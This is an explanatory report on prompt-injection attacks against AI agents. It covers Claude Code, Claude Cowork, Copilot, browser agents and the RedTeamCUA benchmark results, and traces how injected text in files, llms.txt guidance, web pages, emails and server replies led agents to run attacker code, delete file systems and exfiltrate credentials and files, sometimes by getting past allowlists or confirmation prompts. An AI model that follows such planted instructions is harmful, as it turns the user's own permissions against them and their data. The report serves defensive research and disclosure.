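Anthropic has treated related problems as faults to fix. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the company had issued three patches in six months against injection through configuration files. Some of these files also cause Claude Code to ask whether the user trusts the folder. The same article describes an attack through an ordinary project document that did not trigger this question. Such patches close particular routes, and Forever Security reasonably expects others to stay open.

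NVIDIA reported a test of a similar attack, in which a malicious software component inside a project planted an instruction file for Codex. In August 2025, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what a compromised component could already do, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, because the attacker in its test was already running code. That reasoning does not apply to the Downloads folder, because an attacker who can only get a text file saved there has no code running on the machine until an agent follows the file's instructions.

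### Guidance files that point to the wrong place

An instruction file sits on the user's own computer, but websites have begun to publish a similar file for visiting agents, usually named llms.txt. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, and *The /llms.txt file, v2* (Howard, 2024) describes its purpose as providing information to help agents use a website. The file gives an agent a short summary and a list of the pages that matter, without the menus and advertisements that surround the content of an ordinary page.

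The llms.txt format has spread widely. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files, a few of which contained prompt injections. A plugin produced two-thirds of the files, so the sites' owners may never have read them. Its companion report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, found that 2.5% of the files came from parked domains (web addresses with no real site behind them), which were advertising themselves to agents.

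A software company's guidance file often includes the steps for installing its product, although Howard describes the contents as information. A user who asks an agent to set up the product has in effect asked it to follow those steps. The agent relies on the company to have written them correctly.

In research that the press covered in September 2026, the security researcher Alon Hertz surveyed about 15,000 companies and collected 8,565 guidance files from 6,214 live web domains (三村, 2026, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*). The installation and setup steps in these files contained more than 237 references to packages or web addresses that nobody owned, so a stranger could register them. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the references came from 120 sites, or about 2% of the domains, in a sample that included defence contractors,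 large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500.

No attacker had touched these files. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* attributes the errors to causes such as mistyped names, packages that had moved or disappeared, and outdated documentation. The files are like a genuine company brochure that lists a phone number the company has given up. Whoever takes over the number will receive the company's calls.

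Hertz registered some of the unclaimed package names and published harmless packages under them that sent back a notice when installed. The first notice came within four minutes, from a network Hertz identified as belonging to a Fortune 500 company. A second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour, and TechRadar reports a few dozen more after that. Hertz did not break in any further, took no data and has not named the companies.

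A notice of this kind proves that the package's code ran, which is all an attacker would have needed, but it is weaker evidence of who ran it. A programmer following the same page by hand would produce the same notice, and an automated scanner that tries out newly published packages might too. Hertz's controlled tests, which covered five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents, are better evidence on this point. In some tests, the request named only the vendor, and the agent found the official documentation itself and installed the unclaimed package. TechRadar lists Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, among those that did so.

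At least one other person had the same idea before Hertz. The documentation of Clerk, a company that provides sign-in services, used a command name that an agent could mistake for the name of an npm package. Somebody had registered a package under that name, and it sent information about the installing computer to an outside address. Clerk corrected its documentation after Hertz reported the problem. 三村's account does not identify anyone who installed the package because of Clerk's documentation, so the case does not establish that an agent did.

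A vendor that publishes a wrong name usually harms its customers rather than itself. The attacker's code runs on the customers' systems, and they cannot correct the page. The vendor may not notice for a long time. A June audit by webhosting.today (2026) found 110 companies in the hosting industry that published a guidance file, and concluded that none had a control that would detect a change to it. "None" may be too strong, because outsiders can check whether a file is signed but cannot see all of a company's internal monitoring. The audit is still a reason to doubt that many companies guard these files as carefully as they guard their software.

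### A genuine reply from Alibaba Cloud

A trusted source can mislead an agent on purpose, as well as through a mistake or a break-in. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud deliberately sent agents unwanted instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes what happened to a developer, posting on the Chinese forum V2EX as ZengLeiPro, whose AI agent managed cloud services through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, many of the agent's calls began to fail. Some of the replies contained a long English passage addressed to the agent instead of the usual answer.

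The passage contained a request for the agent to send back details of the user's computer and work, including the login name, an email address, the public IP address and the location of the project's code. The request also covered the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. The developer's queries needed none of this. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent sent the information. Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether it received any.

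The developer's checks suggested that the passage came from Alibaba Cloud's server, not from a criminal who had tampered with the tool or intercepted the connection. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, the credential that proves a server's identity, and found it valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The passage also appeared without the official tool, as long as the request was labelled as coming from that tool. The developer ran the checks on a single machine, and one other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company soon removed most of the doubt.

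On December 2, Alibaba Cloud confirmed in a statement that the passage was its own. It said the passage was a security countermeasure triggered by a high rate of calls from an AI agent, and that the details would help it separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. It promised to use such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious activity, and to stop returning them as prompts. A high call rate doesn't fully explain what happened, because the developer also received the passage in reply to a single request. The earlier hour of heavy use may have caused the account to be flagged, but nobody outside the company can tell. It is also unclear whether the promised change is complete.

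In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, website operators planted text to find out whether a visitor was an AI. Alibaba Cloud's motive was probably similar, but it was in a stronger position because its text reached the agent as the response to a call the agent had made, through the company's own tool and over a verified connection. An agent that judged instructions by their sender would have had no reason to refuse.

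Yet a valid certificate only identifies the sender and doesn't help an agent decide whether to follow the request. Alibaba Cloud has authority over its own service. It may refuse a call, limit how many an agent makes or require the user to sign in again, and a sensible agent will usually follow an instruction to wait a minute after an error before retrying. But the contents of the developer's computer and the agent's working instructions belong to the developer, who had asked for some routine cloud queries and had not agreed to share anything else. To refuse the request, an agent would have to compare it with the task the developer had set.

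## Harm to the computer the agent runs on

An agent with the purchasing manager's permissions can read, change and delete files, so an outsider who takes control of it can do the same. The outsider could also steal through the manager's online accounts, but can do a lot of harm on the computer itself even if the manager isn't signed in to any.

Security specialists usually sort harm to a computer by which of three properties an attack damages. Confidentiality means only authorised people see the data. Integrity means files and settings stay as their owner left them, and availability means the owner can use data and programs when needed.

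| Property | Harm to the host | Ordinary permissions that make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An outsider obtains private files or stored credentials | Reading files, plus any means of sending data out |
| Integrity | Files or settings change, or the computer gains unwanted software | Writing files, running commands, installing programs |
| Availability | Data disappears, a service stops, or the computer runs out of capacity | Deleting files, stopping programs, starting work without a limit |

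### The permissions behind each harm

Agents usually have more freedom to read than to do anything else, because they can do little work without reading. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Claude Code at launch could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. To leak a file it has read, an agent also needs a way to send it out, such as a web request, a chat message or an upload, and many everyday tasks provide one.

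The files an agent can reach often include credentials, because programs store passwords and access keys on the computer to save the user from retyping them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a ready-made request that included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to read the colleague's stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came through the user, so this was not indirect prompt injection, and Anthropic notes that safeguards built around the user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect. But the theft required only permission to read files and to send data out, and an agent that accepted the same instruction from a document would have had both.

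In another case, which outside researchers reported to Anthropic, the instruction did come from a file. The user had shared a folder with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and a malicious file in the folder led Claude to upload other files in that folder to the attacker's account. Anthropic has since closed that route. The sandbox had kept the agent inside the folder, as intended, so the attacker could take only what the user had shared, though that could still be a serious loss if the folder held contracts, for example.

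A hijacked agent can harm the integrity of files if it has permission to write to them. An agent that can save a summary in the team's folder can usually overwrite a price list there too. If it can also run commands, it can install software, which can harm more than integrity. The new program can usually read and send files itself, however cautious the agent later becomes, and it may keep running after the agent has finished.

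Deletion is the most obvious harm to availability, but an agent can also make a computer unusable by overloading it. Operating systems can limit the memory and processor time that a program uses. Li and colleagues describe attacks that exhaust an agent's resources as ordinary denial-of-service attacks on a system without such limits. An attack can also overuse the model itself, which many users pay for by the amount of text it processes. Anthropic says that the limit on rounds in the agent loop helps prevent unexpected charges from an endless loop.

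### Two demonstrations from October 2024

Researchers demonstrated severe versions of these harms within days of the release of Claude's computer-use feature. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had Claude visit a web page he had written. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* recounts that Claude downloaded a program from the page and ran it. The program connected the computer to a server Rehberger controlled, which let him operate the computer remotely.

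Jason Martin of HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, asked Claude to set up software by following a PDF that contained an injected instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) reports that Claude recognised the instruction as dangerous and stopped, but deleted the computer's entire file system after Martin revised the PDF. Martin lost nothing of value because the computer was a disposable container that Anthropic supplies for trying out computer use. On a machine with real work on it, the same action would have destroyed everything the agent had permission to delete.

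Neither researcher measured how often the attack worked. Their demonstrations showed that one web page or document could be enough to take over the agent, as Anthropic had warned at the launch.

### What has changed since

Anthropic has added training and automatic screening, and has moved some of the work off the user's computer. Cowork now runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment that disappears when the session ends. If the attack in Martin's PDF succeeded there, it would presumably destroy the temporary environment and leave the user's disk intact. But Anthropic cautions that this isolation does not limit what Claude can read or do through access the user has granted.

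Coding agents still commonly run on the programmer's own machine, where researchers can take them over. In August 2026, Rehberger got Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, to execute an attacker's program after a request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* gives success rates of 60% to 80% for three variants of the attack. Rehberger ran each variant only five times, so the gap between 60% and 80% is a difference of one run. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed and that the mode Rehberger had used, in which Claude Code acts without asking for approval at each step, was not a security guarantee.

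Willison reported the same month that none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models, including Opus 5, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. This is compatible with Rehberger's result, because the evaluators worked through 72 prepared scenarios while Rehberger developed an attack for this one product. The weakness is not limited to Anthropic's products. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026) describes an attack that led both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run an attacker's code when a user asked them to check the security of someone else's software.

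Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and get more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

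### A test computer joined to replica websites

Single demonstrations can't show how agents differ or how often they do harm. The most detailed public test of harm to the host is *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which the team extended in March 2026 with newer Claude models. Most earlier test environments offered either a realistic desktop with unrestricted internet access, which was unsafe for these experiments, or imitation websites with no underlying computer to damage.

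Liao and colleagues combined a computer and websites in one test environment. Their agents operate a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can restore to its starting state after each run. Its browser opens private replicas of a forum like Reddit, a workplace chat service like Slack, and a file-sharing service like Google Drive. An agent can therefore read something on a website and then damage the computer, as it could in real use, without affecting anyone outside the test.

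In every case, the user asks the agent to find instructions on one of these sites and follow them on the computer, for example to install a program, change a setting or download a project. The attacker can write only where any member of the site can, such as in a comment, a message or a shared document. The 864 cases combine nine user tasks with 24 harmful goals, with four versions of each combination.

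The harmful goals cover all three security properties. For confidentiality, the agent has to find a private file on the computer and send it out through the website. The integrity goals involve tampering with files, and the availability goals include stopping a service and filling up the disk. Liao and colleagues classify each act by its immediate effect, so they count deleting a file as harm to integrity even if the loss later stops the computer from working. Martin's demonstration would therefore probably fall under integrity in their scheme, although its most obvious result was an unusable machine.

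A script checked the computer after each run to see whether the harm had occurred. To identify failed attempts as well, Liao and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and judge whether the agent had pursued the attacker's goal. In the main test, they placed the agent directly on the page containing the injected instruction and allowed it ten steps. They tried each attack three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

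| Agent | Attempted the harm | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general model | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, general model | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, general model | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves every request | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user blocks the harm when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

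The two rows for Operator, an early computer-using agent from OpenAI, differ only in how the user responds to its warnings and requests for confirmation. The lower figures apply if the user stops the attack whenever Operator raises an alert or asks about a harmful step. Much of Operator's apparent safety therefore depended on the user intervening.

Attack success also depended on the user's request. Attacks on the computer-use version of Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 47% of cases when the request was loosely worded and 39% when it was more detailed. The rate fell to zero when the user asked the agent only to find and report the instructions, without carrying them out. GPT-4o still did harm in 37% of cases with that restriction, so the restriction is not dependable for every model. Liao and colleagues tested the restriction with only some of their attacks.

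### Attempting harm and completing it

The gap between attempts and completions was widest for theft. No agent sent out a private file through the forum or the file-sharing site, even in three attempts, though GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the file-sharing cases. Over chat, where sending something takes fewer steps, GPT-4o tried in every case and succeeded in 30%. Counting only completed attacks would wrongly suggest that theft through the forum was no longer a risk.

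Completion is the product of two quantities:

share of attacks completed = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed.

For the computer-use version of Sonnet 3.5, the rates in the table imply that about 42% of attempts succeeded (31.2 divided by 74.4). If the agent had been skilful enough to finish every attempt, with no change in its judgement, its attack success rate would have risen from 31% to 74%. When attacks fail only because the agent lacks the skill to complete them, that protection will disappear as its maker improves the agent.

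The attempt rates are less certain than the completion rates because they depend on a model's reading of a record, which is easier to dispute than the state of a disk. The ten-step limit may also have cut off some thefts that the agent could have finished. But the newer models are a more direct test of what happens as skill improves.

For this second test, Liao and colleagues used 50 cases and made each agent start from the beginning, so it had to find the page itself. They allowed 50 steps and then inspected the runs by hand. The table gives one outcome per case and leaves out runs that ended for other reasons.

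| Agent | Completed the harm | Never reached the page | Tried but fell short | Ignored the instruction | Recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 11 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
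| Operator, user approves every request | 21 of 50 (42%) | 11 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Operator, user blocks the harm when asked | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 have the same score for almost opposite reasons. Sonnet 3.7 never identified an attack, but in 22 cases it got lost or could not finish the task. Opus 4.6 always found the page. It identified the attack in half the cases and carried it out in the rest, so the user was protected only when it identified the attack. Opus 4.5 had nearly the same skill but identified only three attacks, and it did the most damage of any agent tested.

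Liao and colleagues chose the 50 cases in which attacks on the earlier agents had succeeded most often, so the percentages do not estimate how often these agents would do harm in general. When placed directly on the page, Sonnet 3.7 had failed all 50, compared with 43% of the full set. The selection may have been somewhat easier for newer models, since the cases were not chosen for their effect on those models.

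The comparison supports Liao and colleagues' main warning, that greater skill without better defences leads to more harm. It also shows that skill and defences can improve together, as they did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers link the improvement to Anthropic's more advanced defences, but the test cannot separate the effect of those defences from the effect of greater general capability, which might make a model better at noticing that a request makes no sense.

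Agents' lack of skill now protects users even less. RedTeamCUA's virtual machine comes from OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop tasks used to test computer-using agents. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was completing 86% of the tasks in the current version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). An agent that can do most office work on a computer can probably also find a file and send it somewhere. Only newer tests can show whether current models have improved as much at recognising attacks.

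The replicas simplify the problem in ways that could overstate or understate the risk. Liao and colleagues assumed in each attack that the attacker had guessed roughly what the user would ask for and, in many cases, the name of a file on the user's computer. A real attacker would often guess wrong. On the other hand, they used a single general pattern for their injected instructions, while a determined attacker could tailor the instructions to the target. They also tested only text on websites, not documents already on the computer, such as the supplier's proposal.

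Liao and colleagues checked full runs with Sonnet 3.7 and Operator to see whether agents that completed the harmful action also finished the user's task. All of them did, so the user would have received the program or setting they had asked for.

### A coding agent that refused one route and accepted another

A model that recognises one dangerous action may miss another with the same result. NVIDIA's researchers found this with two agents and a software project they created for the purpose. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes the research, which they presented at a security conference in August 2025. They took the position of an outsider, who can usually post a bug report or propose a change to a public project.

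A software project's bug report contained an injected instruction to run code from elsewhere. When a user asked Anthropic's demonstration agent to help with the project's open problems, the agent followed the injected instruction, and researchers gained control of the computer. Cursor, a widely used coding agent, refused the same instruction and warned the user of the risk.

The researchers then proposed a change that added a malicious component to the project. When the user asked Cursor to review proposed changes, it installed the component to test the change. The component's code ran and gave the researchers the control that Cursor had just denied them.

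NVIDIA does not report how many times it ran either test, so the example doesn't show how often Cursor would refuse. But it shows why a refusal is weak evidence that a computer is safe. Installing components is a normal part of testing a change, and a human reviewer in a hurry might have installed them too. The agent would have needed to question a step in its own assignment, as the assistants in Howard's quiz would have needed to question the sixth problem.

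### Requests that look harmless

*Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, August 2026) examines this weakness on a larger scale. It argues that models tend to refuse openly destructive requests, such as deleting system files, but often accept requests that resemble ordinary work. It adds that an attacker usually has more to gain from the second kind. A stolen key or an installed program can provide lasting access, whereas wrecking a stranger's computer earns most thieves nothing. Saboteurs and extortionists, however, can benefit from the damage.

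The researchers built 444 cases using a setup much like RedTeamCUA's, with a virtual machine and replicas of the same three kinds of site. They left out attacks on availability, which they considered too conspicuous. The attacker's goals ranged from getting the agent to open a page or follow an account, to having it send out local files, to having it download and install software. As in RedTeamCUA's main test, the agent started on the page with the injected instruction and could take up to ten steps. The researchers ran each model once on each case.

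| Model | User gave a loosely worded request | User specified the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 82.0% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.4% | 45.9% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 57.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.8% | 36.9% |

Zhang and colleagues call these attack success rates, but they counted an attack as successful whenever the agent showed an intention to carry out the injected instruction, even if it didn't finish. The figures are therefore comparable to the attempt rates in RedTeamCUA, and comparing them with its completion rates would exaggerate the danger. As in RedTeamCUA, a more detailed request from the user reduced the rate for every model but left a substantial risk.

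The study shows that recent models often go along with requests of this sort. It is weaker evidence that they treat openly destructive requests differently, because Zhang and colleagues did not test those alongside the others. The older agents in RedTeamCUA frequently carried out destructive requests. Attacks with integrity goals, which included deleting system files, succeeded against the computer-use version of Sonnet 3.7 in more than half of cases. Some of the goals in the new study are also clearly harmful, such as sending out account credentials and the files that control who may log in to the computer.

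Other evidence suggests that the contrast is only partial. Claude stopped at the first version of Martin's PDF, and Cursor refused the bug report. Liao and colleagues also found that attacks on critical system files succeeded less often than attacks on ordinary or private ones, which they take as a hint that agents recognise that system files are important. A model may protect the operating system, which its owner could reinstall, more carefully than the owner's documents.

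Operator's low rates in RedTeamCUA depended on a user who would block every harmful step. Zhang and colleagues tested a less reliable user by letting four of the models consult a novice, simulated by another language model, before going ahead with something suspicious. The simulated novice approved 55% to 83% of the requests, depending on the model and the site. Three human volunteers without expertise approved 69% to 77% of the same requests.

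Allowing the models to ask for confirmation did not reduce the attack success rate in any of the eight model-site combinations tested. The rate rose by an average of about eight percentage points, and for GPT-5.1 on the forum it doubled, from 21% to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that confirmation amplifies these attacks because approval makes the agent more willing to continue.

That explanation is plausible, but the rise may be partly due to chance and to how the combinations were chosen. The percentages are consistent with samples of 33 cases, where one extra success adds three points. In three of the eight combinations, the increase was no larger than that. The researchers also chose combinations in which attacks had done comparatively badly before, and results picked for being low tend to be higher on a second run even if nothing else changes. The approval rates are more reliable,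 and they are enough to undermine the assumption behind Operator's best score. A novice asked whether an agent may install one more component has little basis for deciding, since the right answer depends on what the component contains.

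## Harm to connected accounts and services

The purchasing manager could run the agent in a disposable virtual machine that holds only the supplier's proposal. If the manager also signs the agent in to the firm's email, a hijacked agent can still read the mailbox, send messages from the manager's address and delete old messages. The mailbox is on the email provider's servers, so resetting the virtual machine would not restore the deleted messages or recall those the agent sent.

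### Why a service accepts a hijacked agent's actions

When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a credential to send with each request until the session ends, so the site does not ask for the password again. An agent working in the same browser uses the same credential. An agent that reaches a service without a browser usually holds an access token, a code the service issues so that a program can act for the account's owner. Either way, the service can check whether the account is allowed to do something, but not whether the owner asked for it.

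People who receive messages from a hijacked agent can also find it hard to tell that something is wrong. If a manager's agent is hijacked and emails the accounts department with new bank details for a supplier, the message comes from the manager's real address and may continue an existing conversation, so the usual advice to check the sender would not help.

Access to email can also give access to other accounts, because many services send password resets and sign-in codes to the owner's mailbox. The code is supposed to show that the person signing in is the owner, but an agent that can read the mailbox can read the code too.

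Browsers' same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, prevents a page from one site from reading another site's information, even if one page is embedded in the other. A person can still copy text between tabs, and an agent acting for that person often can too. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with built-in agents and reported in April 2026 that four of them created ways around the policy. They demonstrated an attack that got OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, to pass a user's information from one site to another that shared the page, roughly as if an advertisement beside an inbox had obtained the emails. They found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's browser, Comet.

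The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. The least risky, Firefox's AI Mode, was also the most limited, and the researchers knew of no clear way to fix the problem without limiting what the agents can do. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the team's report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The team had more productive exchanges with Google, Brave and Microsoft, which partly funded the research.

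### Three conditions for data theft

Not every agent with a signed-in account can leak data to an outsider. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together make theft possible:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent is exposed to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written or altered.
- The agent has a way to send data out.

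The thief needs data worth taking, a way to instruct the agent and a way to receive the result, and each condition provides one of these. The purchasing manager's task can easily meet all three conditions. Bowley's *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* lists supplier documents as an example of untrusted input. Suppose the team's folder contains a rival firm's confidential quotation, and the supplier's proposal contains an injected instruction to obtain it.

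| Condition removed | How the manager could remove it | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Give the agent a separate folder containing only the proposal | The agent has no quotation to send |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Use the agent only for documents the firm wrote itself | The supplier has no way to instruct the agent |
| A way to send data out | Block email, web access and other outside connections during the task | The agent may copy the quotation into its summary, but the summary stays inside the firm |

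These measures protect accounts and services by limiting what the agent can do, so they don't depend on the model recognising the injected instruction. The manager therefore doesn't need to know the model's attack success rate, or whether a new attack would raise it.

Each condition is harder to remove in practice than it appears in the table. An agent in an empty folder may still hold private data from earlier conversations. The firm's own documents may include passages pasted from outside. Ways to send data out are the hardest to count, because almost any contact with the internet can carry data, including the request a program makes when it loads an image. The agent can also deliver the quotation without sending anything, by saving its summary in a shared folder that the supplier can open.

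A single tool can also meet all three conditions. An email account contains private messages, receives messages from strangers and can send replies. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The connector let an agent read bug reports that anyone could file, read its owner's private projects and publish proposed changes where an outsider could see them.

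By June 2025, Willison had collected cases of this kind of theft from more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. Almost all the vendors had fixed them promptly, usually by blocking the route attackers used to send data out. This is often the fix that least reduces an assistant's usefulness, since an assistant that cannot read private data or outside documents is of little use at work. But a vendor can block these routes only in its own product. If a user connects an email tool from one company to a publishing tool from another, neither company controls the combination. Willison concludes that users themselves must avoid combining access to private data, exposure to outside documents and a way to send data out.

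The rule applies only to theft. An agent with no outside connection could still delete the team's folder if the supplier's proposal contained an instruction to do so, and an agent with no private data could still place an order. To cause these harms, an attacker only needs to get an instruction to an agent that has permission to act. Removing untrusted content would prevent them, but the other two remedies in the table might not.

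### EchoLeak and the five-month repair

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw, since fixed, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. An outsider could send an employee one email containing an injected instruction, and Copilot could then gather internal data and pass it to the outsider. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

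In its own account, *EchoLeak*, the research group Aim Labs explains that the attack could expose anything in the model's input. This included the whole chat history, files and messages that Copilot had retrieved from the company's Microsoft account, and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name. Copilot's default settings met all three of Willison's conditions. Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, also titled *EchoLeak*, adds that the attack got past several protections, including a Microsoft filter designed to detect indirect prompt injection.

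Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further problems in May, and that the full repair took five months. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called that very slow for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. The delay is an exception to Willison's observation that vendors usually acted promptly. Gruss also said that Microsoft had already tried to block such attacks at several points, which suggests that it is difficult to close every route by which data can leave a product with so many of them.

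Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers and that customers did not need to do anything. Aim Labs also says no customers were affected, but it cites Microsoft's confirmation, so its statement is not independent evidence. Microsoft was probably the only party with the records to check. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper describes EchoLeak as the first "real-world" attack of its type. The product was real and widely used, but the known attack was carried out by Aim Labs' researchers.

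### Claude Cowork and the permitted destination

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, ran its code in a virtual machine that could connect to only a short list of internet addresses, which should have removed the third condition. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could still get out.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user shared a folder of confidential property documents with Cowork, added a document from elsewhere, and asked Cowork to use it to analyse the folder. An instruction injected into the added document led Cowork to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The estimate included financial figures and partial US social security numbers. Cowork did not ask for approval at any point.

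PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, a different malicious document led Opus 4.5, a more resistant model, to send out customer records. The tests show that both models could be misled, but they didn't measure how often.

The upload succeeded because Anthropic's own service was on the list of permitted addresses. Cowork needs that service to run, but an attacker can have an account there too. Anthropic later wrote that it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, when permitting an address also permits everything a program can do there, which in this case included uploading files to a stranger's account. A company that lets its agent reach a popular file-sharing service has the same problem, since its employees and an attacker may both use it.

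To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a check inside the virtual machine. The check blocks any request to Anthropic's service that lacks the credential Anthropic issued for that Cowork session, so a request using an attacker's credential fails. Anthropic's servers could not have made this check because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program.

The repair was sound but came late. Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic then released Cowork, a product for non-programmers, with the same weakness. It advised users not to share sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions, but also promoted Cowork as a way to organise their desktops. PromptArmor gave this conflict as its reason for publishing, and agreed with Willison that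 it was unfair to expect ordinary users to spot signs of prompt injection. After PromptArmor published, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

The attack sent the stolen file from the user's computer to an online service. Cowork can also use connectors, which link it to services such as email. PromptArmor did not use connectors in the attack but expected them to be a major source of risk for ordinary users.

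PromptArmor later found a similar problem at Microsoft. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that planted content led Copilot Cowork, which acts with its user's Microsoft permissions, to disclose financial and personal data. The agent leaked the files through emails and Teams messages, which the product approved automatically. The attack often worked even with recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic could fix its own flaw without removing any ordinary function, but messages are harder to restrict because an office agent needs to send them.

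### PleaseFix and agents in the browser

EchoLeak and the two Cowork cases were thefts, but an agent in a signed-in browser can do more than steal, because it can use almost any button its owner can. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on five browser agents under the name PleaseFix. The table lists outcomes from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, all from the company's own demonstrations.

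| Agent | What the attacker controlled | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email to the victim | Sent out the victim's Gmail messages, shared the entire Google Drive, and helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation | Sent out private files from the computer and gave the attacker control of the victim's 1Password account, which stores passwords |
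| ChatGPT Atlas | A link under a social media post | Sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account and, in a separate test, filled an Amazon basket for delivery to the attacker |
| ChatGPT Atlas | False entries in the browsing history | Gave the attacker access to a private code repository |
| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browsing history | Deleted working servers in the victim's account with Amazon's cloud service |
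| Copilot in Edge | False entries in the browsing history | Disclosed the victim's browsing history |

Zenity also showed Comet and Gemini using software already running on the victim's computer to give an attacker control of it, and Edge using such software to corrupt a database. A browser agent can therefore harm both online accounts and the computer it runs on.

Zenity calls these zero-click attacks, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. The victim still had to ask the agent for something, but the requests were ordinary, such as summarizing the inbox or replying to an invitation. The Claude attack worked even in a mode where the agent is supposed to ask before it acts. The zero-click label doesn't fit the attacks through browsing history well, because they began with a click by either the user or the agent.

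In the Amazon test, OpenAI's checkout restrictions prevented Atlas from completing the purchase itself. Atlas instead asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order on the victim's card. OpenAI's restrictions did not apply to another company's assistant acting for the same customer. Zenity does not report whether Amazon charged the card or sent the goods.

Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, and Zenity announced in March 2026 that Perplexity had dealt with the underlying problem before publication. In its summary of the full research, however, Zenity reports that it got past the block twice, and that each fix closed the route it had disclosed but left the agent's underlying behaviour unchanged. 1Password said the cause was in Perplexity's browser, not its own product.

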